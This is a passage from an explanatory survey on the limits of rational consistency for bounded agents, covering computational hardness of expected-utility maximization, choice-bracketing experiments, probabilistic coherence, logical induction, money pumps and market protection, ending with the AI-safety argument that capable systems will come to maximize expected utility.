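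Camara's last theorem extends this to every rule that is both consistent and tractable. A Hadwiger separable utility function has a large group of decisions that don't interact with one another, and on some menu that group leads the agent to choose badly in the same way. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the best possible payoff that any such rule can guarantee falls to zero. The theorem covers many objectives, including the square root of total income.

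An agent that gives up the axioms can do much better with a greedy algorithm. The agent makes its decisions one at a time, taking account of its earlier choices and assuming that every later decision will yield nothing. In the last example, it buys one joint share and then 99 solo shares, which is the best possible portfolio. In general, the algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff, as long as a larger amount never makes the agent worse off and additional amounts bring diminishing returns.

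Even with the guarantee of a half, a greedy agent can make plain mistakes. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and the agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. It can choose to get an apple on either heads or tails, and it can also choose to get a pear on heads. If it decides about the apple first, it chooses heads, because heads is slightly more likely. The pear then adds nothing, and the agent has fruit 51% of the time. If it decides about the pear first, it takes the pear on heads, then chooses the apple on tails, and always has fruit. The order of the decisions shouldn't matter, but it changes the choice. In Camara's terms, the algorithm breaks the continuity axiom because it treats even the smallest gain in an earlier decision as more important than any gain in a later one.

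Dropping only the continuity axiom would not make good tractable choices consistent. An agent could find one portfolio with the best consistent rule it has and another with the greedy algorithm, then keep whichever is better. It would do at least as well as the consistent rule on every menu and would still get at least half the best payoff. But its priorities would change from menu to menu, so it could choose A over B in one case and B over A in another. This comparison is Camara's best argument for inconsistency, because it holds for any sensible measure of how close a choice is to the best. For the fruit problem, Camara also gives a randomized algorithm that guarantees about 63% of the best payoff, and a randomized agent can make different choices from the same menu.

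Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many objectives, an agent's choices can have any two of these properties, but not all three: they are tractable, they are close to optimal, and they satisfy the axioms. Exact maximization is intractable, bracketing is not close to optimal, and the greedy algorithm violates the axioms.

### What the theorems assume

All the impossibility results depend on unproved conjectures. The theorem about interchangeable decisions needs only P ≠ NP. The trilemma needs the stronger conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NP, even with a limited set of hints prepared in advance for each problem size. Camara assumes an even stronger conjecture, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, to show that only Hadwiger-separable functions are tractable. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard puzzle about logical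 statements grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, even with such hints. The results that certain utility functions are tractable need none of these conjectures.

In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists who responded believed that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open. In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI had published computer-checked proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computing the permanent of a table of numbers therefore takes more than any polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Many experts thought VP ≠ VNP had to be proved before P ≠ NP, but it does not establish any of Camara's three assumptions.

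### How much inconsistency does this imply?

The theorems are about the worst menus an agent could face, and those menus may be rare. Camara replies to this objection with an example in *Tractable Choice*, a shorter article from 2023. Suppose an algorithm finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus but needs a year for the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and pick something reasonable if no answer has appeared. Camara accepts that this may be a sensible way to choose, but points out that it isn't expected utility maximization, which has to find the best option every time. The reply is correct, but it also shows that the theorems imply little about the amount of inconsistency, since they allow for an agent that breaks the axioms on 1% of menus as well as one that breaks them all the time.

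All-or-nothing choices also cause part of the difficulty. If the investor with red and blue shares could buy half of each, they would receive exactly $1 in every event, and the puzzle would disappear. More generally, when amounts are divisible and the investor dislikes risk, finding the best portfolio is a standard problem that computers solve quickly, even for thousands of assets. But some decisions can't be divided. Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, gives the example of an insurance company that must accept or reject each client's contract, when one bad summer of wildfires could trigger many of the payouts together.

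Faster computers help much less here than they did with imprecise arithmetic. If an agent compares every combination, a computer a thousand times faster lets it handle only ten more yes-or-no decisions. But it can already compare every combination within a small group of related decisions, so an agent that knows which of its decisions interact most strongly can remove many of its worst mistakes.

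Echenique, Golovin and Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2011. According to Camara, they showed that if any utility function fits a finite record of what a consumer buys within a budget, then a tractable one does too. Camara calls the tractability axiom "toothless" in that setting.

The two findings are compatible. Many utility functions fit a finite record of purchases, and at least one of them is easy to maximize, whereas Camara's theorems concern risky choices from every possible menu, of any size. An agent could memorize the best choice for each menu on a finite list, so tractability never forces a mistake on a particular menu. The finding about consumers means that an economist can't use such a record to prove that someone's tastes are too complicated to satisfy. But the easy utility function that fits a consumer's past purchases may not describe what they want. Gilboa,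 Postlewaite and colleagues treated what the consumer wants as part of the problem, and found that the problem was hard in the same sense as maximum cut.

### How people bracket

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that the mistake with the two gambles is not limited to those amounts. People who take the sure £2.40 give up 10p on average to avoid a risk, because the gamble is worth £2.50 on average. With the losses, they keep the risk even though they could avoid it without giving up anything on average. Anyone who makes each choice separately, and who would give up more to avoid a risk in one range of amounts than in another, will make some pair of choices like this. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and more money.

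The exceptions are people whose attitude to a given risk doesn't depend on how much they already have. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) likewise notes that for some such preferences, narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices. But even these people are safe only if the risks are independent. If the risks can be correlated, as in the example of the solo and joint shares, only a risk-neutral bracketer is safe. This matches Camara's result for investors who care about total income.

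When Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with small real stakes, 28% of participants chose the worse pair. With imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, about 60% did. In three other problems with large imaginary stakes, 40% to 50% of people made choices that left them $50 or $75 worse off than an alternative with the same risk. Using all the choices, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people make about 89% of their decisions with narrow brackets. This estimate is less secure than the counts of people who chose a clearly worse option, because it assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

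Their experiment can show that someone isn't bracketing broadly, but not that they are bracketing narrowly, since they might be doing something else. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed three experiments that could rule out either broad or narrow bracketing. People divided money between risky assets, divided money between other people, or shopped for imaginary goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Each problem had several parts, and only the combined result counted. The same parts appeared in different problems, so the experimenters could check whether people treated a part the same way whatever the other parts were.

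Between 40% and 43% of the participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, allowing for small errors, and at most about 15% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Roughly half fitted neither description. When Ellis and Freeman instead matched each person to the closest model, they classed about three quarters as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad bracketers, and 5% as partly taking the other decisions into account. Because so few people were in between, Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing is a rule of thumb that people either use or don't.

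Computational hardness can't directly explain these results, because two yes-or-no decisions have only four combinations. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed them for the original problem, nobody in the laboratory and only 6% of people in a survey chose the worse pair. People may bracket small problems out of a habit that suits the larger ones in their lives, but neither team tested this. Kőszegi and Matějka instead suggest that keeping separate mental budgets saves attention. Ellis and Freeman add that people may not know how to consider the decisions together, or may not realize how much they would gain. If so, general education doesn't seem to teach them, since Rabin and Weizsäcker found that it had no significant effect on how often people chose the worse pair.

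## How consistent can the beliefs of a limited reasoner be?

Camara's agents have too many combinations of choices to compare. An agent that wants coherent beliefs has a similar problem, because the probability it gives to one claim limits what it can give to others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal will each vote yes or no. An agent gives a probability of 0.8 to each of three claims: that Ann and Ben will vote differently, that Ben and Cal will, and that Ann and Cal will. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together are not. At least two of the three people must vote alike, so at most two of the claims can be true. A bookmaker can sell the agent a one-dollar bet on each claim for 80 cents, collect $2.40 and pay out at most $2. The guaranteed profit is 40 cents, or about 13 cents per one-dollar bet.

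### Why coherence is hard to check

A world is a complete list of votes, so three voters make eight worlds. The agent's probabilities are coherent if there is a way to spread a total weight of 1 over the worlds so that each claim's probability equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes how to find the best Dutch book when there is one. The bookmaker chooses bets, with stakes adding up to one unit, to maximize the worst result over all the worlds. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of worlds, but each additional voter doubles that number.

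Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and is as hard as anything in NP. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives the short version of the proof. The problem is in NP because coherent probabilities always have a short demonstration. If the agent states *k* probabilities, at most *k* + 1 worlds need any weight. For example, giving a weight of 1/3 to each of the three worlds in which only one person votes yes shows that a probability of 2/3 for each claim about the voters is coherent, because each pair votes differently in two of those three worlds.

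Checking whether probabilities are coherent is at least as hard as any problem in NP. If an agent gives probability 1 to thousands of statements such as "Ann votes yes, or Ben votes no, or Cal votes yes", its probabilities are coherent only if the statements can all be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. So if P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure can always tell whether a set of probabilities is coherent.

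*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) points out that coherence can be hard to check even when the logic is easy. Suppose we have a long list of pairs of voters and want to know whether the two voters in every pair could vote opposite ways. We can find out quickly by fixing one person's vote, giving that person's partners the opposite vote, and continuing until everyone has a vote or someone needs two. But suppose an agent gives each pair a probability of 0.8 of voting opposite ways, and a bookmaker wants to know whether selling it a bet on every pair would guarantee a profit. The bookmaker then has to find the largest number of pairs that can split their votes at once. This is the maximum cut problem, which also made the investor's portfolio hard to choose.

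### Bettors who combine only a few claims

Finding bets that exploit an agent's incoherent probabilities also takes computation. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bettors who can combine at most *k* claims in one set of bets. An agent is safe from these bettors exactly when its probabilities are coherent within every group of *k* or fewer claims. The agent in the voting example is safe from bettors who combine two claims but not from those who combine three.

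Checking every group of *k* claims is tractable for any fixed *k*. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, and each group needs only a small calculation. But the work grows quickly with *k*, since the same claims contain about eight trillion groups of five. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-sized list of linear constraints on the probabilities of small groups of claims can guarantee full coherence. Dragonevskiy concludes that a limited agent can be coherent only up to some level.

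How much an agent can lose by stopping at a low level depends on how its claims are connected. Suppose nine voters sit in a ring, each choosing between two options, and the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to each neighbouring pair voting differently. Nine is odd, so at most eight pairs can differ. If a bettor sells the agent a bet on each pair for $0.90 that pays $1 if the pair differs, the bettor collects $8.10 and pays out at most $8, a guaranteed gain of about one cent per dollar staked. Any eight of the claims can consistently have any probabilities, so a bettor limited to eight bets cannot guarantee a profit. The loss can be much larger in other networks of claims. In some very large ones, the pairs in any small group could all vote differently, but barely more than half of all the pairs can do so at once. A bettor limited to small groups could not guarantee a profit against an agent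 that was certain of every claim, but one who could combine enough bets would take almost half the agent's stake.

### A market in unproved statements

Graded coherence concerns how claims fit together, not how confident a limited agent should be in a claim it can't yet work out, such as that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if the digit is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't done the calculation can't meet that requirement, so it needs some other standard.

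*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard of consistency for limited reasoners by weakening the rule against Dutch books. The weaker rule forbids only unlimited profits from limited risk, and only for bettors who work in polynomial time. The paper describes the agent's beliefs as a market that opens once a day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

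A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. Its running time can grow at most polynomially with the number of days. To judge a trader, Garrabrant and colleagues value its shares in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day can lose only a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

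Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. For a single trader, the algorithm finds prices at which the trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices might not exist if traders reacted abruptly. An example is the statement "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, and otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price at which it did neither. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither somewhere in between. To handle many traders, the algorithm combines their orders into those of one large trader, including more traders each day, and sets prices as it would for a single trader.

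Several good properties follow, and each proof describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed. Prices settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices are also coherent, because if a statement and its denial stayed at 51 cents each, a trader could sell one share of each every day and gain two cents each time, without limit. This holds even for statements that nobody can prove or disprove, since one of the pair is true in every world.

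A logical inductor also learns patterns well before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to be certain of its output on the number *n* is to run it, which might take until long after day *n*. The inductor still eventually learns to assign a probability near 1, by day *n*, to the output being 0, 1 or 2. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, it also learns to assign about 10% to such a digit being a 7.

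### What logical induction does not promise

A logical inductor's beliefs can still be incoherent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing the prices on any finite number of days leaves a logical inductor a logical inductor, so its prices could be arbitrary for the first million days. Their own algorithm is incoherent every day. At any time it has given a price above zero to only finitely many statements, so there are always long statements for which it gives zero to both the statement and its denial. More computation eventually removes any given incoherence, but others always remain among longer statements.

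The theory also doesn't guarantee that learning is fast enough to be useful. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that from some day on, its price for the *n*th statement is about right by day *n*. They place no limit on how late this starts. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and the known guarantees on its rate of learning are poor. The algorithm also does no metareasoning, so it can't choose which statements to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't put an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could do or estimate how much computation a given task would take.

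The criterion also allows any trader to make a limited profit, and it allows unlimited profit for traders who need more than polynomial time or are willing to risk unlimited losses. An agent that satisfies the criterion could therefore still lose all its savings to a Dutch book early on.

### Learning which advice to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for decisions rather than for probabilities of statements. It considers an agent that faces one decision after another and cannot always work out what its options are worth. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a set of simple programs, called hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and the reward to expect from it.

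The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have a good reason to ignore any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must keep trying that hypothesis's recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards must grow without limit.

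Oesterheld and colleagues use a bet on π to show how the tests work together. In each round, the agent chooses between a varying sure payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π (0 or 1), which it can't calculate in time.

The first test alone rules out little, since an agent could pass it by always betting on the digit and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. Suppose, though, that one hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis forever, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average when the agent tries it, so this promise also holds, as would a promise of 0.499. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of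 one half and the sure payment, and by the first test the agent must earn that much on average. Because it can't predict the digits, it has to take the sure payment when this is more than a half and the digit when it is less, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

An agent can pass both tests by auctioning its decisions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. The agent also gives every hypothesis small allowances so that it gets further chances to bid. For example, hypothesis number *i* might receive 1/(*n i*²) in round *n*. The total given out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. This agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it evaluates.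 Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent with the same limit on its running time as the hypotheses can't pass.

Such an agent avoids Dutch books only in the limit. If walking away guarantees a certain amount, the agent eventually earns at least that amount on average. Its total losses can keep growing, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the tests would also make the agent's estimates become coherent, as a logical inductor's prices do.

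Unlike a logical inductor, this agent makes decisions. There is also a known way to build it, which is not true of Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program. But the agent may choose badly for a very long time before it learns.

### Is partial coherence worth having?

De Bona and Staffel (2017) argue in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that even when an agent can't be fully coherent, becoming less incoherent can be worthwhile, because certain ways of doing so always make its beliefs more accurate.

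In the voter example, the nearest coherent probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 are 2/3 each. Inaccuracy can be measured with the Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If two of the claims turn out true, moving to 2/3 each lowers the agent's inaccuracy from 0.72 to 0.67. If none is true, the only other possibility, it falls from 1.92 to 1.33. The agent becomes more accurate in both cases, and would even if it moved only part of the way. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* shows that some such move also reduces how much a bookmaker can take from the agent. Konek thinks this defence of partial coherence needs a small adjustment.

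The guarantee covers only particular changes to an agent's beliefs, so a more coherent agent isn't always more accurate than a less coherent one. Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its denial, while another assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. Only the second agent is coherent, but if the statement is true, the first is far more accurate.

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that an agent's degree of coherence can depend on luck. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a storm will arrive, a 25% chance that it will arrive with rain and a 30% chance that it will arrive without rain. The last two should add up to 50%, not 55%. If the storm arrives and the forecaster updates in the usual way, dividing by 50%, the chances of rain and no rain become 50% and 60%, and the excess doubles from five points to ten. If the forecaster had instead learned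 that there was no storm, no incoherence about rain would have remained, provided the probabilities for that case were coherent. The forecaster's reasoning is equally good in both cases, so Babic doubts that degrees of coherence can measure how rational someone is. This is a strong objection to ranking agents by their coherence, but it doesn't affect De Bona and Staffel's result, because the forecaster could still gain by repairing whatever incoherence remained in either case.

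Thorstad makes a different objection in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. A limited agent has to choose ways of thinking, and the ways that give the most accurate beliefs are often not the most coherent. Take someone who judges which of two cities is larger from a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. A popular rule, called "take the best", is to stop at the first clue that separates the cities. Suppose that three cities score as follows, with higher scores suggesting a larger city:

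| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The take-the-best rule ranks C above B and B above A. These judgements are consistent, but they don't use the last three clues, all of which favour A. A more careful person might keep checking clues until one city leads by two. They would then judge A larger than B after five clues, B larger than C after four, and C larger than A after only two, so their judgements would form a circle. Counting all five clues every time would remove the circle in this example and put A first, but with other scores even a full count can produce a circle.

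Having more methods to choose from can have the same effect. In another of Thorstad's examples, someone shopping for an aunt works out carefully which of two cereals she would prefer. After that, the shopper relies on memory and only occasionally rethinks the question. Meanwhile, the favourite cereal gradually becomes smaller and more expensive. One week the shopper judges from memory that the aunt would prefer it, and the next week, after rethinking, that she would prefer the other, although neither the cereals nor the aunt changed between those two weeks. A shopper who used the same crude rule every week might never contradict themselves, but would keep buying the first cereal after it had become the worse choice.

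Thorstad accepts De Bona and Staffel's mathematics, but their theorem compares finished sets of beliefs and leaves out the thinking that produces them. To move towards the nearest coherent beliefs, an agent has to work out what they are, and in general that is at least as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete. An agent that spends time on this has less time to look at a fourth clue.

Some corrections take little computation, however. Dragonevskiy extends the guarantee to graded coherence, so an agent that corrects its beliefs just enough to make every group of three claims coherent also improves its Brier score in every possible world. This correction is tractable for groups of a fixed size. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against choosing a way of thinking for its coherence than against correcting the resulting beliefs afterwards. Thorstad also argues from constructed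 examples, and doesn't measure how often the more accurate method is less coherent or by how much.

According to Thorstad, defenders of coherence have three possible replies. They can say that rationality requires coherence but that agents shouldn't always pursue it, in which case an incoherent agent may deserve no criticism. They can insist on coherence even when it makes beliefs less accurate, but then they have to explain why anyone should be rational in this sense. Or they can weigh coherence against accuracy, but then they have to say how much coherence counts. A referee also suggested that an agent should first choose its methods for their accuracy and then apply them as coherently as it can. Thorstad has some sympathy with this but doubts that coherence should always come first even at the second stage.

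Weighing the two seems the most promising reply. The difficulty about weights largely disappears for an agent judged only by its results, such as a bounded-optimal program. Such an agent should use computation for coherence only where that improves its results.

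## When does an inconsistency cost the agent anything?

Many inconsistencies never affect an agent's results. The professor with circular preferences in Gustafsson's example lost $60 only because a dean made the right offers in the right order. The same preferences would be harmless if the department never changed anyone's contract.

An exploiter must know about the inconsistency. The dean must know how the professor ranks the contracts, and a bookmaker must know the agent's probabilities and find bets that exploit them, which can be hard to compute. The exploiter must also offer trades that the agent will accept. Someone with circular preferences about a rare mineral can't be exploited by anyone who has none of it to sell. Since each round usually brings in very little, the exploiter must repeat the trades many times. The agent must also fail to notice, because a professor who is back on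 contract A with $60 less can refuse the next round.

An agent can lose money even when no one is exploiting it, because ordinary price changes can lead it through the same cycle of trades. Shopping records give some idea of how much money is at risk.

### How much could someone take from ordinary shoppers?

Suppose bread is $1 a loaf and coffee $2 a bag in March, and a shopper buys two loaves and four bags for $10. In April the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four loaves and two bags, again for $10. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost $8. The shopper has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, which no fixed set of tastes can explain. An exploiter who could buy each basket for $8 and sell it to the shopper for $10 would make $4 on sales of $20.

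Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use this profit to measure how inconsistent a shopper is. For a circle of *n* purchases, where $x_l$ is the basket bought at prices $p_l$, their money pump index is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} p_l \cdot (x_l - x_{l+1})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} p_l \cdot x_l}$$

with $x_{n+1}$ standing for the first basket again. The index is 20% for the bread and coffee.

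The paper calculates the index from the supermarket scanner records of 494 households in an American city between 1991 and 1993, adding up each household's food purchases over four-week periods. Of these, 396 were inconsistent at some point. But for a typical violation the index was only about 6%, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213, and for most households it was below 10%. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher indices.

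Even the 6% may not be real inconsistency. The records show shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as the typical coupon discount, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient by construction, but it rejected consistency for about 5% of the violations only after they cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size.

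The number of inconsistent households is a poor measure of how irrational they were. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, and only three or four of the 494 broke the rule. These simulated shoppers had no tastes, so breaking the rule less often can't mean that they shopped better.

The index also assumes an exploiter who knows every purchase, whom Echenique and colleagues call fictional. Twenty-six purchases can form about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> different circles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment with the same title, showed that averaging the index over all of a shopper's violations is computationally hard. But an exploiter needs only the most profitable circle, which standard methods find quickly, so this difficulty protects shoppers less than it might seem.

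A large index doesn't always mean that the agent is easy to exploit. Echenique and colleagues construct a circle of three purchases in which the index approaches 100%, although in two of the steps the rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. An agent that trades only when it sees a definite improvement would refuse those two steps and never complete the circle. Andrews makes the related complaint that the index can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly. Whether an agent is exploitable also depends on what counts as a pump. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes two kinds, which correspond to two different standards of consistent shopping.

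### How competition protects an inconsistent agent

An exploiter who offers bad trades can lose customers to rivals who offer better ones. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proved that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds even if the consumer's tastes change from day to day and they are completely wrong about how they will behave later.

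*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example with three days. The agent starts with 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, and its utility from each day is the logarithm of what it consumes. It always gives later days half the weight of the present one. On the first day it therefore gives the second and third equal weight, and it wrongly expects to do the same on the second day. On the second day, it actually gives the third half as much weight as the second.

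| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Many traders, first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Many traders, second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A trader with no rivals first sells the agent an even split of the last two days, then sells it back an uneven one, each time at the highest price the agent will accept. The agent ends up with less on all three days. If many traders compete, the agent makes the same two changes of plan at fair prices and ends up with what it had at the start.

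If the agent foresaw its own behaviour, it would also be safe from the single trader, because it would reject every offer that would earn the trader a profit. Foresight didn't save the professor, whose preferences were circular at a single moment, but this agent's preferences conflict only between days. In an earlier version of the theorem, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that if trading has a cost, Dutch books can arise, but only against agents who mispredict their own behaviour.

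The theorem doesn't cover every kind of inconsistency. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points out that the theorem requires time-separable preferences, which means the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on what the agent consumes on other days. This rules out habits, for example, and preferences as circular as the professor's.

### What competition doesn't prevent

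An agent can avoid a Dutch book and still be harmed. In another of Laibson's examples, the agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades in a competitive market until it has 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because the agent gains half a unit on the first day. But by its standards on each of the three days, it would have been better off keeping what it started with. Foresight doesn't change the result in this example.

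Competition also does little to protect someone who is mistaken about one seller's product. Laibson notes that a person who believes apples will save their life still pays the market price for apples. If they believe that only one farm's apples can save them, that farm can charge them far more.

Lenders can exploit even a very slight mistake in borrowers' predictions of their own patience. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka study borrowers who underestimate how much they will want to put off repayment. Suppose each borrowed dollar is worth a dollar to the borrower, and the burden of a repayment grows with its square, so that repaying $1,000 feels like losing $500 and repaying $2,000 feels like losing $2,000. Interest rates are zero. Someone who foresaw their own behaviour would borrow $2,000 and commit to repaying it in two instalments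 of $1,000. Another borrower will give the second instalment only 70% of its proper weight when the first is due, but expects to be slightly more patient than that. Competing lenders will offer this person $2,430 with a choice of repaying $1,560 at the first date, or $1,000 then and $1,430 later. The borrower signs expecting to repay the $1,560, but when the first date comes, chooses the two instalments. They borrow too much, and their net benefit falls from $1,000 to about $910.

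Nobody profits, since the lender gets back exactly what it lent. The borrower loses as much by overestimating their patience by 1% as by 20%, because any overestimate makes them expect the cheap repayment. So a small error in an agent's beliefs about itself doesn't guarantee a small loss.

Hidden fees are similar, except that firms can profit from them. A printer in Laibson's slides costs $29.99, but printing 500 pages a month for four years costs $2,400. Competition may return some of that money to buyers by lowering the printer's price. Heidhues and colleagues argue that it can't return all of it, because if the up-front price fell too low, people who didn't want the product would buy it anyway and avoid the fees. A rival also has little reason to warn customers, because those who understand the fees do best to stay with the firm that charges them, pay its low basic price and avoid the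 extras.

Firms can also profit from imprecise valuations like those in Khaw and colleagues' model. If shoppers judge each product with some random error and buy whichever looks best, firms can charge more than their costs, by an amount proportional to the size of the error. Laibson reports that with normally distributed errors, going from ten competing firms to a million reduces this margin by only 68%. In the usual textbook model of competition between a few firms, the same increase would reduce it by 99.999%.

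Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket how it turned out, and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a ticket gains $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 otherwise. Nine out of ten people who ask will hear good news and buy a ticket, losing $1.10 on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that people can be exploited in the same way in a market where they speculate in an asset with no value of its own. In the 2006 version of the paper, they add that the market limits how much these people can lose.

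This way of deciding closely resembles Vul and colleagues' one-sample policy, which works well only if errors are about equally bad. A seller who knows how the agent decides can arrange the options so that its errors are expensive. A policy that is optimal in one environment can therefore start losing the agent money when such a seller appears.

### When is a check worth its price?

An agent that checked every decision for inconsistency would waste most of its effort. By the rule for valuing a computation, it should check only when the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of checking. If the agent has *S* at stake, an exploiter could take a fraction ε of it for certain, the chance of meeting such an exploiter is *q*, and a check that always works costs *c*, then checking pays when

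$$q\,\varepsilon\,S > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad S > \frac{c}{q\,\varepsilon}$$

This threshold is derived rather than empirical, and the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an exploiter is certain to appear and can take 0.2% of the stake, and a check costs $0.13. Checking then pays on stakes above $65. If only one trading partner in ten is an exploiter, the threshold rises to $650. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold falls by a factor of ten.

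A patient opponent can keep each trade below the threshold at which preventing the loss is worthwhile. If each trade has a stake of $60, the agent loses 12 cents and is right not to spend 13 cents to prevent it. After 1,000 trades, it has lost $120.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how long the benefit of a check lasts. If the opponent finds a new inconsistency each time, 1,000 checks would have cost $130, so the agent did better without them. But if the opponent uses the same inconsistency every time and one check repairs it, the agent could have saved $120 by spending 13 cents at the start.

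The agent can't know at the start that the opponent will come back, but it can keep a running total of its stakes on each type of question and check before the trade that would take the total above $65. In this case that is the second trade, so the agent loses 12 cents on the first, pays 13 cents for the check, and is safe from then on. Its losses and the check together never exceed 26 cents, twice the price of a check, whatever size of trade the opponent chooses. The agent should keep totals by type of question rather than by opponent, because an opponent can change its name. Keeping them also takes some effort, though usually much less than a check.

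Accounts help less when repairs don't last. The agent can then accept only bets that look better than fair by at least 0.2% of the stake. An opponent who could have taken at most 0.2% now makes nothing, and the agent misses only trades that looked barely worth making.

### Must capable AI maximize expected utility?

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable AI systems will come to maximize expected utility because others could exploit them if they didn't. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested an early version in 2007 and 2008. A later restatement, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes irrationalities as "opportunities for self-improvement" and concludes that a system that can redesign itself will work to become more rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed the exploitation argument in works including *Coherent decisions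 imply consistent utilities* (2017).

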